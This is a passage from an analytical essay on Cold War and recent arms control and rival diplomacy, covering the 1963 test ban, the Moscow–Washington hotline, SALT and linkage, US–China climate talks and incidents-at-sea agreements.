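|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | Some, for a full ban | None |

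Part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote in December 1962 that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections, and that he would accept them. Dean, who had been talking informally and without an interpreter, insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer, but Kennedy was still waiting for the Soviet Union to match an American concession.

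The dispute over the number of inspections can be illustrated with a hypothetical year in which seismometers record 100 unexplained tremors, five of them secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test, they have about a 31% chance of finding at least one in seven visits and about a 14% chance in three. Better seismometers could have helped inspectors choose sites, which could have been worth more than extra visits.

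In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections a year "should not be impossible to resolve" (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). They mentioned an idea from neutral countries to set a total number of inspections that could be used over several years. A press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the Western offer, which also failed, at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

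Khrushchev objected mainly to the inspectors themselves. In 1962 the US ambassador in Moscow thought him "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their talks. Kennedy offered security precautions for the inspectors' journeys and promised not to use the visits for other intelligence. Khrushchev compared such promises to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When the American envoy Averell Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

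At the same meeting, Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, ports and airfields to guard against surprise attack, if the West admitted Soviet ones. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev excluded missile bases. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument, because Khrushchev appears to have objected most to visits that might reveal his most vulnerable weapons. Domestic politics also mattered. Kennedy told Khrushchev that he considered inspections essential, "not just because of the concern of our Congress", acknowledging that Congress was one of the reasons.

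### Moscow, July 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy announced that the three governments would soon hold high-level talks in Moscow on a full test ban. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. This was a limited concession. American officials expected the Soviet Union to begin another test series soon and could not begin their own until the summer of 1964, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*. Khrushchev nevertheless let Soviet newspapers print the speech, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech reports that he told Harriman no president since Roosevelt had made a better statement.

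On 2 July Khrushchev publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Washington and London had proposed a treaty with the same coverage in August 1962. When talks opened on 15 July, he said he would no longer accept even two or three inspections, so the negotiators gave up on a full ban and turned to the partial one.

The negotiators also had to keep other issues out of the treaty. Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, but his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, eventually agreed that the test ban would not depend on it. Harriman stopped pressing for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because he expected the Soviets to respond by bringing up American weapons in Europe. The Americans gave up a clause that would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return got a right to withdraw from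 the treaty. The parties initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September.

Khrushchev's reasons are less certain. In his *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist world, by getting almost every other country to sign. Harriman thought the theory was still "too nebulous" to affect American tactics. Khrushchev also told him that there had already been enough tests. After the large Soviet series of 1961 and 1962, the Soviet Union had less to lose by giving up further atmospheric tests.

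The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to try again for a test ban, and both mentioned arms control in their last messages of the crisis. But they then argued about inspections for most of a year. Even coming close to nuclear war did not overcome the transparency–security trade-off, and they reached agreement only by leaving out underground tests, which raised that trade-off.

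### Detecting tests from outside

A test in the air scatters radioactive dust and gas, which the wind can carry across borders. The United States discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 when filters on its aircraft caught such debris. Sensitive pressure gauges on the ground can also record the low-frequency sound wave from a large explosion.

Water carries sound efficiently, so underwater microphones can pick up an explosion thousands of kilometres away. In space there is no air to absorb the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons from a bomb, so satellites can detect them directly. The United States launched its first pair of satellites for this purpose in October 1963, a week after the treaty came into force. Early monitoring of space was therefore limited, but a secret test there would also have been expensive and difficult.

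Seismometers detect underground tests by recording waves that travel through rock. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake usually slides one mass of rock past another, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. The difference is often clear in a strong signal, but background noise can hide it in a weak one.

Unmanned seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, which the negotiators called "black boxes", might have helped. Khrushchev suggested three sites, but Kennedy replied that all of them lay outside the most active earthquake zones, so stations there would detect more tremors but do little to identify which were earthquakes. He asked for stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and in January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the sites. The two sides were getting closer on the stations, but they ended further apart on visits by inspectors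 than they had begun.

### What the ban changed

The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's annual dose from nuclear fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and fell to about 0.005 by 2000. Even the peak was only about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, but it reached almost everyone on earth. The treaty accounts for only part of the decline, since radioactive material also decays. It also did not stop all atmospheric tests, because France, which refused to sign, continued them until 1974 and China until 1980. But both superpowers expected to conduct more series of tests in 1963, so fallout would probably have been much worse without the ban.

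Underground testing expanded greatly. By the usual counts, the United States conducted about 90 underground tests through the end of 1962 and more than 700 between then and 1992, when it stopped. The Soviet Union had conducted two by the end of 1962 and almost 500 by 1990. American officials were preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, before the Senate had voted on the treaty. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from an estimated 4,000 warheads in 1963 to an estimated 40,000 in 1986.

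These numbers support the view that the treaty was a public-health measure that did not stop the arms race. Khrushchev had told Harriman that a test ban would satisfy the public that nobody was contaminating the air any further, which would be a "big thing indeed", but that the arms race would continue.

Kennedy and Macmillan had expected more. In April 1963 they wrote that one agreement would "inevitably" create confidence and make others easier. The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but the test ban didn't necessarily cause them. The US secretary of state had begun sounding out allies about the spread of nuclear weapons in December 1962, before the test ban existed.

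Supporters also hoped the ban itself would keep new countries from getting the bomb. Harriman told Khrushchev that the Americans believed no country could do so without testing in the atmosphere. India, a party to the treaty, disproved this in 1974 by conducting its first nuclear explosion underground.

The public-health view explains more of what happened. The treaty did set useful precedents by showing that Moscow would sign without getting its non-aggression pact and that the Senate would approve a deal with a hostile power. But it may have delayed a full ban by removing the fallout that had alarmed the public.

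The carve-out lasted through the war in Vietnam and the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and the treaty's original parties never again tested in the atmosphere. Some underground explosions leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty forbids. Washington and Moscow complained about each other's leaks, but neither withdrew. The ban was easy for them to keep, however, because they could still develop new warheads through underground tests.

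### The unfinished ban on underground tests

In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit came into force only in 1990, after they had worked out how to measure explosions at each other's sites. By then, on-site visits of the kind Khrushchev had refused were becoming routine.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States, China, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026). Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, but promised not to test unless the United States did. The treaty's worldwide sensor network already operates,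 but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He assigned the job to the Department of War, but the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*), so it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. The energy secretary and the head of the US nuclear weapons agency reportedly told the White House that explosive tests were not feasible (Arms Control Association, *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*). Experts consulted by Losey (2025, *Experts*) thought other nations would test too and use the opportunity to catch up.

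In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, said that China had used "decoupling". Decoupling means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. When the United States tried this in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966, the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt.

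The public evidence is weak. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. A US official said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando, a seismologist at the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, said the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was faint and came from a single station. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he could neither confirm nor rule out a nuclear test. The organisation that runs the treaty's sensors found two tiny events 12 seconds apart and could not determine their cause. China called the accusation a pretext for new American tests.

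The dispute resembles the one in 1963 but concerns much smaller explosions. American officials then worried about missing tests below five kilotons, while the alleged Chinese preparations involve tests below one. The parties also lack an agreed definition of an explosion, a problem better sensors cannot solve. Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that the 1996 treaty does not define the term, and that China and Russia may think the treaty permits very small nuclear chain reactions.

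They could still help with the evidence. American officials say China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States permits near its site in Nevada, according to Newsday. The US nuclear weapons agency set off a chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss the allegations.

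### A hotline for emergencies

The hotline was a teletype link, which sends typed text, not a red telephone. The negotiators chose teletype because they feared that leaders talking by telephone might make hasty decisions or misunderstand an interpreter. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Operators tested the hotline every hour. One of the original operators recalled in eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* that the Americans often sent baseball scores and the Soviets passages of Russian literature.

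American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in the Mediterranean. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack, and Kosygin told Egypt. The hotline's designers had intended it for this kind of message, since American military movements after the attack could easily have looked threatening.

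Two days later Kosygin used the same machine to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Johnson made no counter-threat and replied that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. The two exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the crisis eased. Simon and Simon mainly credit the calm American response. They also found a danger in the line's speed, because leaders who reply within minutes may decide before slower and better information reaches them. Moscow had told a KGB officer to find out informally how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but he met his American contact too late for the answer to matter.

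During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October to complain that Israel had broken a ceasefire. Washington received his *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) at 12:36 p.m., and Nixon replied at 1:10. The most dangerous message came through the Soviet ambassador the following night. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev proposed sending American and Soviet troops to Egypt together and warned that he might otherwise act alone. The United States put its forces on alert worldwide. Both governments used threats to influence each other even though the hotline was available throughout.

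A hotline can correct a mistake about what the other side is doing, but it can't remove a real conflict of interest. The Moscow–Washington hotline has survived partly because neither government has to reveal a secret or give up a weapon to use it, and a leader who receives a lie over it is no worse off than one who receives the same lie through an ambassador. Rivals have adopted the idea elsewhere, including in US–China military phone lines and the channel for AI incidents announced in 2026.

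### The 1971 agreement on accidents

On 30 September 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to move the hotline to satellites and signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each would also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems and give advance notice of missile launches beyond its own territory towards the other country. They would use the hotline for urgent messages.

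The agreement has no inspectors. Each side can use its own radars and satellites to detect the other's missile launches and check whether they were announced, but it cannot check safeguards inside the other's bases or be sure of learning about every accident. Incentives help make up for this, because a government that accidentally launches a missile towards its rival badly needs the rival to know it was an accident. Getting the rival to believe the message is harder, especially if the two are already close to war.

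The agreement has no expiry date and remained in force after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, as Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* notes. It does not limit those arsenals, so neither government could gain military freedom by leaving it.

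## Keeping talks apart from other quarrels: SALT and the US–China climate talks

Moscow signed the test ban in 1963 after giving up its demand for a non-aggression pact, so the treaty did not depend on progress elsewhere. Rivals do not always agree to negotiate this way. The United States objected in 1969 when the Soviet Union wanted to discuss nuclear missiles separately from other disputes, as did China in 2021 when the United States wanted to discuss climate change separately.

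### Nixon's policy of linkage

The superpowers were about to announce the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in August 1968 when Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and President Johnson postponed the talks. Richard Nixon, who took office in January 1969, made such linkage a general policy. In a letter to his senior officials, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, he wrote that "crisis or confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another" could not last long side by side. He wanted Soviet leaders to understand that they could not cooperate where it suited them and exploit tension everywhere else, though he said he did not want artificial connections between the details of different negotiations.

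Soviet leaders preferred to keep arms talks separate from other disputes. On the day of Nixon's inauguration, their foreign ministry announced that it was ready to discuss missiles. After Nixon met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in February, an American diplomat judged that the Soviets were "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage", according to the Office of the Historian. The diplomat thought they might suspect Nixon of making arms control wait for a settlement in Germany, as Eisenhower had done.

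Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, mainly wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. A National Security Archive document records the American side complaining to Dobrynin that Moscow supplied 85% of North Vietnam's military equipment. Dobrynin asked whether Washington wanted Moscow to give Hanoi an ultimatum. He had found a problem with the policy, because pressing a rival about its ally achieves little if the ally won't obey.

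The United States told the Soviet Union in June 1969 that it was ready to begin SALT, although it had not received the help it wanted. The Soviet government did not agree until October, and the talks opened in Helsinki in November.

### The mining of Haiphong

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam launched a large offensive against the South with Soviet weapons. Nixon was due in Moscow on 22 May for a summit with Brezhnev, at which they hoped to sign the first SALT agreements. In April American bombers accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships while bombing the North. The Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) quotes a memo in which Nixon told Kissinger that "we cannot let the Soviet Summit be the primary consideration". He added that he intended to cancel the summit himself unless the situation improved.

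On 8 May, two weeks before the summit, Nixon announced that American forces were mining Haiphong and North Vietnam's other ports, through which most Soviet supplies arrived. Kissinger writes in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that the bombing and mining threatened everything his secret channel to Dobrynin was meant to build.

Moscow protested but kept to the date of the visit. In *Mr Nixon's Mission to Moscow. Search for Status Quo*, a newspaper column from the time, Jain thought it remarkable that the visit went ahead, since Khrushchev had broken up the 1960 Paris summit over the U-2 incident. On 24 May, Soviet leaders berated Nixon about Vietnam for about three hours at Brezhnev's country house, then served him dinner. Two days later, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT agreements.

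Brezhnev had several reasons to go ahead with the summit. He had tied his own standing to better relations with the West. The CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972), a memo written on the day of the signing, judged that he had gained room to manoeuvre and probably strengthened his position. Petro Shelest, the Ukrainian party leader who had come to represent the opposition to détente, had just suffered an important setback. The West German parliament was due to vote on 17 May on treaties accepting the post-war borders in Eastern Europe, and cancelling the summit could have endangered them. Nixon had also visited Beijing in February, so a quarrel with Washington might have pushed the United States closer to China.

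Neither government followed Nixon's theory of linkage. The Soviet Union cooperated with the United States while American forces were mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Nixon signed an agreement with the Soviet Union even though it was the main supplier of a North Vietnamese offensive that was still under way.

### Limits on missiles and on defences against them

The Interim Agreement, one of the two main SALT I agreements, froze the number of long-range missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) for five years.

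| Ceiling under the Interim Agreement | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | About 1,600 |
| Launchers on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet ceilings were higher because the Soviet Union had been building faster. The United States accepted the difference partly because the agreement left out bombers, in which it was well ahead. The agreement also did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the United States had already begun fitting several to one missile. Both sides added thousands of warheads over the following years while keeping to the freeze on launchers. Trachtenberg's complaint that a Soviet build-up followed the 1972 agreements is correct, but the Interim Agreement left much of that build-up unrestricted.

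The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against missiles and had no expiry date. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains that a country facing such defences has an incentive to build more offensive weapons to overwhelm them.

For example, suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and expects 200 of them to survive a surprise attack, which it considers enough to deter its rival. The rival then installs 150 interceptors, each of which can destroy one warhead. Only 50 of the 200 would now get through. To get 200 through again, the country needs 350 to survive. If a fifth of its warheads survive, it must own 1,750, so it now has a reason to build 750 more in response to the rival's 150 interceptors.

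The interceptors also make a first strike more tempting, because they have to stop only the missiles that the strike failed to destroy. Interceptors in 1972 were much less reliable than those in the example. But a government planning its forces years ahead had to allow for improvements in its rival's defences, so a freeze on missiles was unlikely to last without limits on defences.

Each side could have two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not form a regional defence, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States chose one in North Dakota but shut it down within a few months of completing it. Atomic Archive's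 *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* adds that the treaty prohibited developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

The rules on radar were a safeguard against breakout. A country could perhaps build interceptors quickly and in secret, but the large radars needed to guide a nationwide defence took years to build and were easy to see. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, which would make them less useful for guiding interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar broke this rule because it stood far inland.

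### The ban on interfering with satellites

Neither SALT I agreement provided for on-site inspection. Each side relied on its own national technical means, such as satellites. The ABM Treaty, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, bars each party from interfering with the other's national technical means, so neither could, for instance, blind or shoot down a satellite that was checking compliance. According to NTI, a research organisation that works on nuclear risks, the parties also agreed not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. A country could not start covering its silos to keep them out of photographs.

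The treaty protected monitoring only if it complied with international law, so it covered satellites in orbit but not spy planes like the U-2. It also allowed existing construction practices to continue, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof didn't have to remove the roof.

A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with complaints in private. There, Soviet officials objected to shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during construction. The United States said the shelters protected the work from the weather, but it made them smaller in 1977. Schelling and Halperin had expected compliance disputes to be settled through this kind of negotiation.

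Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, but not spare missiles in a warehouse or warheads under a missile's nose cone. The next agreement, SALT II, therefore counted every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads if the country had ever tested that type with several. This let both sides avoid inspections that might have revealed weapon designs, but it overcounted the warheads on some missiles.

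### SALT II without ratification

Members of Congress also used linkage, sometimes against Kissinger's wishes. In 1974, mainly to help Soviet Jews, they denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. A month later, the Soviet Union rejected a trade agreement with the United States. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Kissinger had preferred to press Moscow privately, since a concession is more humiliating when the other side has publicly demanded it.

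President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 and would have had to scrap some 250. A lower ceiling of 1,320 applied to missiles with multiple warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The treaty was to run until the end of 1985.

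The treaty was in trouble in the US Senate before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Critics thought it allowed the Soviet Union too many heavy missiles, and an argument about Soviet troops in Cuba delayed the debate. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 9 votes to 6 in November, short of the two-thirds majority the full Senate would have needed. Soviet forces entered Afghanistan in the last week of December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, which never took place.

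Each government nevertheless said it would respect the treaty's limits as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" as a candidate, but he continued this policy as president. In 1985 he had an older submarine dismantled so that a new one would not take the United States over a limit. The Soviet Union dismantled older missiles and submarines as it deployed new ones, but it never made the cut to 2,250, because the treaty had not come into force. The Reagan administration accused it of deploying a forbidden new missile and of encrypting test data to prevent verification, which Moscow denied.

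Both sides had practical reasons for restraint. The treaty limited the Soviet Union's heaviest missile to ten warheads, but American planners thought it could carry 20 or more. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for it, so ten extra warheads per missile would have added 3,080, more than the United States could have matched quickly. Moscow had reason to worry about American cruise missiles and new submarines. Satellites let each government see most of what the other was doing, and the unratified text defined violations, which purely tacit restraint would not have done.

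The limits were also easy to observe at first, because American forces did not reach them until new submarines and cruise missiles arrived in the mid-1980s. Soon afterward, in May 1986, Reagan announced that the treaty would no longer determine American force levels. That November the United States exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. The Soviet invasion had stopped ratification almost immediately, but the limits lasted nearly seven more years and ended mainly because of disputes over arms.

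The ABM Treaty let a party leave on six months' notice if it considered its "supreme interests" to be in danger, as Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* explains. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, although relations with Russia were good. He wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea, and he no longer thought the United States needed the bargain because he no longer regarded Russia as the main threat. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty banning multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But the two presidents had signed a new agreement to cut deployed warheads three weeks earlier, so cuts in weapons did not always require limits on defences.

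### An oasis in a desert

The United States and China are the world's two largest emitters of greenhouse gases. In 2014 Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced national climate targets, which helped prepare the way for the 2015 Paris Agreement, as The Diplomat's *Li Shuo on China-US Climate Diplomacy* (2021) recounts. By the time Joe Biden became president in January 2021, the two governments were in dispute over trade, technology, Hong Kong, Xinjiang and Taiwan.

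Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, tried to keep climate out of these disputes. At a briefing on 27 January (White House, 2021), he called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said the two countries needed to "compartmentalize". He also promised that the United States would never trade its other concerns for progress on climate.

The next day, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about Kerry's promise (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, 2021). Zhao Lijian, the ministry's spokesman, said that climate cooperation was unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse in winter, according to E3G's *Surprisingly, climate is presenting an early test of Biden's China doctrine*.

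The foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated the point to Kerry on 1 September, saying that an oasis surrounded by deserts will sooner or later become desert too (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry*, 2021). He told Washington to stop treating China as a threat and to take "concrete steps" to improve relations. Kerry answered that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, 2021).

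Wang's position was almost exactly Nixon's in 1969. Only the United States saw the climate talks as a carve-out, since China had said from the start that it did not intend to protect them from other disputes. China still negotiated, and it issued joint statements with the United States in April 2021 and at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November, ten weeks after Wang's warning.

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China claims Taiwan as its territory and regards such visits as support for the island's independence. It retaliated with large military exercises and eight other measures, which its foreign ministry listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended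 climate talks, as well as cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.

The list did not include trade, which mattered far more to China's economy. Several of the measures concerned things Washington had been asking for, especially military contacts and help against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that drug gangs made with Chinese chemicals. China could therefore express its anger while doing itself little harm.

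Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks when they met in Bali on 14 November 2022, 101 days after the suspension. Progress was slow, partly because of another quarrel over a Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. When Kerry visited Beijing in July, Wang used the meeting to demand that the United States follow the one-China principle and handle Taiwan properly, China Daily (2023) reported. Kerry suggested that climate cooperation could help redefine the whole relationship, according to DW's *Climate could reset US-China relations, says US envoy* (2023). This was also linkage, but he hoped that climate cooperation would improve the rest of the relationship rather than suffer from it.

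In November 2023 Kerry and his counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, reached an agreement at Sunnylands, an estate in California. The two governments published it the day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. Both governments supported a global goal of tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030 and said that their next national targets would cover all greenhouse gases, including methane. They also started a joint working group. The agreement contained no promise to phase out coal and no penalty for missing a target, and neither government could inspect the other's emissions.

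The joint effort lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. It then gave notice that it was leaving the 1992 convention underlying the Paris Agreement. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations notice *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7* (2026). The US Environmental Protection Agency has also stopped sending emissions data to the UN, Gettysburg Connection reports, which makes existing commitments harder to check.

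Trump sent no delegation to the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, and China did not take over the role the United States had given up, according to *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026). The conference ended without a formal agreement. That month, Xi, Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, agreed to increase supplies of petrol and other refined oil products, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). China and the United States could still cooperate on energy, but the US government no longer wanted to cut emissions.

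### Who can use cooperation as a lever

These cases suggest that the side that wants cooperation more gives its rival leverage. Suppose talks are worth 10 to one government and 2 to the other. The less interested government can threaten to stop the talks unless its rival makes a concession that loses the rival 4 and gains the government making the threat 4. The rival does better to give up 4 than to lose 10, and it has reason to believe the threat, because the other side would lose only 2 by carrying it out. If the talks were worth 10 to both, the government making the threat would be risking 10 to gain 4, and its rival could reasonably doubt it. The less interested government can also use its leverage without demanding anything, by acting against its rival's interests elsewhere, confident that the rival won't end the talks in protest.

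Nixon had this second kind of advantage in May 1972. His memo is good evidence that he was prepared to lose the summit, because he wrote it privately and had no reason to bluff Kissinger. But he also wanted a diplomatic success in an election year, so the difference between the two sides was probably smaller than the memo suggests. The Soviet Union tolerated the mining but did not stop arming North Vietnam.

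By December 1979 Carter had much less to withhold. NATO had just decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet leaders had good reason to doubt that the Senate would approve SALT II, so a threat to withhold the treaty would have had little force. Carter also stopped grain sales and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, but Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

Kerry plainly wanted the climate talks more than China did. Brookings' *The risk of John Kerry following his own China policy* cites three people familiar with his thinking, who said he considered climate by far the most important issue between the two countries. This helps explain why China suspended the talks, but it did not obviously gain anything by doing so. The United States made no visible concession on Taiwan before the talks resumed. Kerry had promised never to trade other issues for climate,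 and a government that keeps such a promise can be hurt by a suspension without giving in.

The Biden administration did make a concession to get help with fentanyl. In November 2023 it lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police laboratory that the United States had accused of involvement in abuses in Xinjiang, and China resumed cooperation against drugs. Fentanyl was killing large numbers of American voters every year, which made it hard for the administration to wait. A government that wants cooperation more than its rival does is easier to pressure, but whether it gives way also depends on how long it can wait and whether it fears that one concession will invite further demands.

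### How much the climate talks were worth

Perhaps China suspended the climate talks because it expected a pause to do little harm. Climate change is an enormous danger, but a 101-day break in discussions about several decades of emissions probably did almost nothing to worsen it. By contrast, a collapse of SALT could have led both sides to order weapons that would remain in service for decades.

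Recent emissions support this explanation. China's emissions had been flat or falling for two and a half years by November 2026, a period that includes the collapse of cooperation with Washington, according to Boise State Public Radio's *China and the U.S. are still the biggest polluters* (2026). The decline came from solar and wind power, batteries and electric cars, industries that Chinese leaders began building about twenty years ago to modernise the economy and clean city air. American emissions rose in 2025. In both countries, domestic policy seems to have mattered much more than the talks. China's environment minister said in June 2026 that the absence of individual countries would not slow global cooperation, according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026).

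The talks had some value because agreement between the two largest emitters made it easier for other countries to agree. The 2014 announcement preceded the Paris Agreement, and a month after Sunnylands almost every country endorsed the goal of tripling renewable energy. The 2026 conference, which failed without American delegates, is weaker evidence of this because the European Union, Canada and others had also been softening their policies.

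Low stakes cannot explain all eight of China's measures. The military talks concerned the risk of war, and China stayed out of them for much longer than it stayed out of the climate talks. Defence policy talks did not resume until January 2024, and the regional commanders did not speak until that September. In July 2024 China also halted nuclear arms talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese leaders were evidently willing to suspend talks about serious dangers when they thought Washington needed those talks more than they did.

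## Preventing clashes at sea: the US–Soviet and US–China agreements

Some of the talks that China cancelled in August 2022 were about safety at sea, under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). The American and Chinese defence ministries signed the MMCA in 1998 to make accidents between their ships and aircraft less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement for the same purpose in May 1972. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting through some of the worst years of the Cold War, but China has refused to meet the Americans during political quarrels.

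### Collisions and mock attacks

Until about 1960, most of the dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to learn about radars and bases, and Soviet fighters attacked them. The naval historian David Winkler, in a passage quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), says these clashes killed more than 100 American and Soviet airmen. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, cite an account that puts American losses alone at over 200.

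In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and the risk of a clash at sea grew. Soviet captains steered across the path of American aircraft carriers, which must hold a steady course into the wind while planes take off and land. Crews pointed guns at each other, and pilots practised attack runs on ships. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped against the American destroyer USS *Walker* twice in two days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier USS *Essex* and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

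Because a mock attack looks like a real one until the last moment, a captain must risk either losing the ship by waiting or starting a war by firing first.

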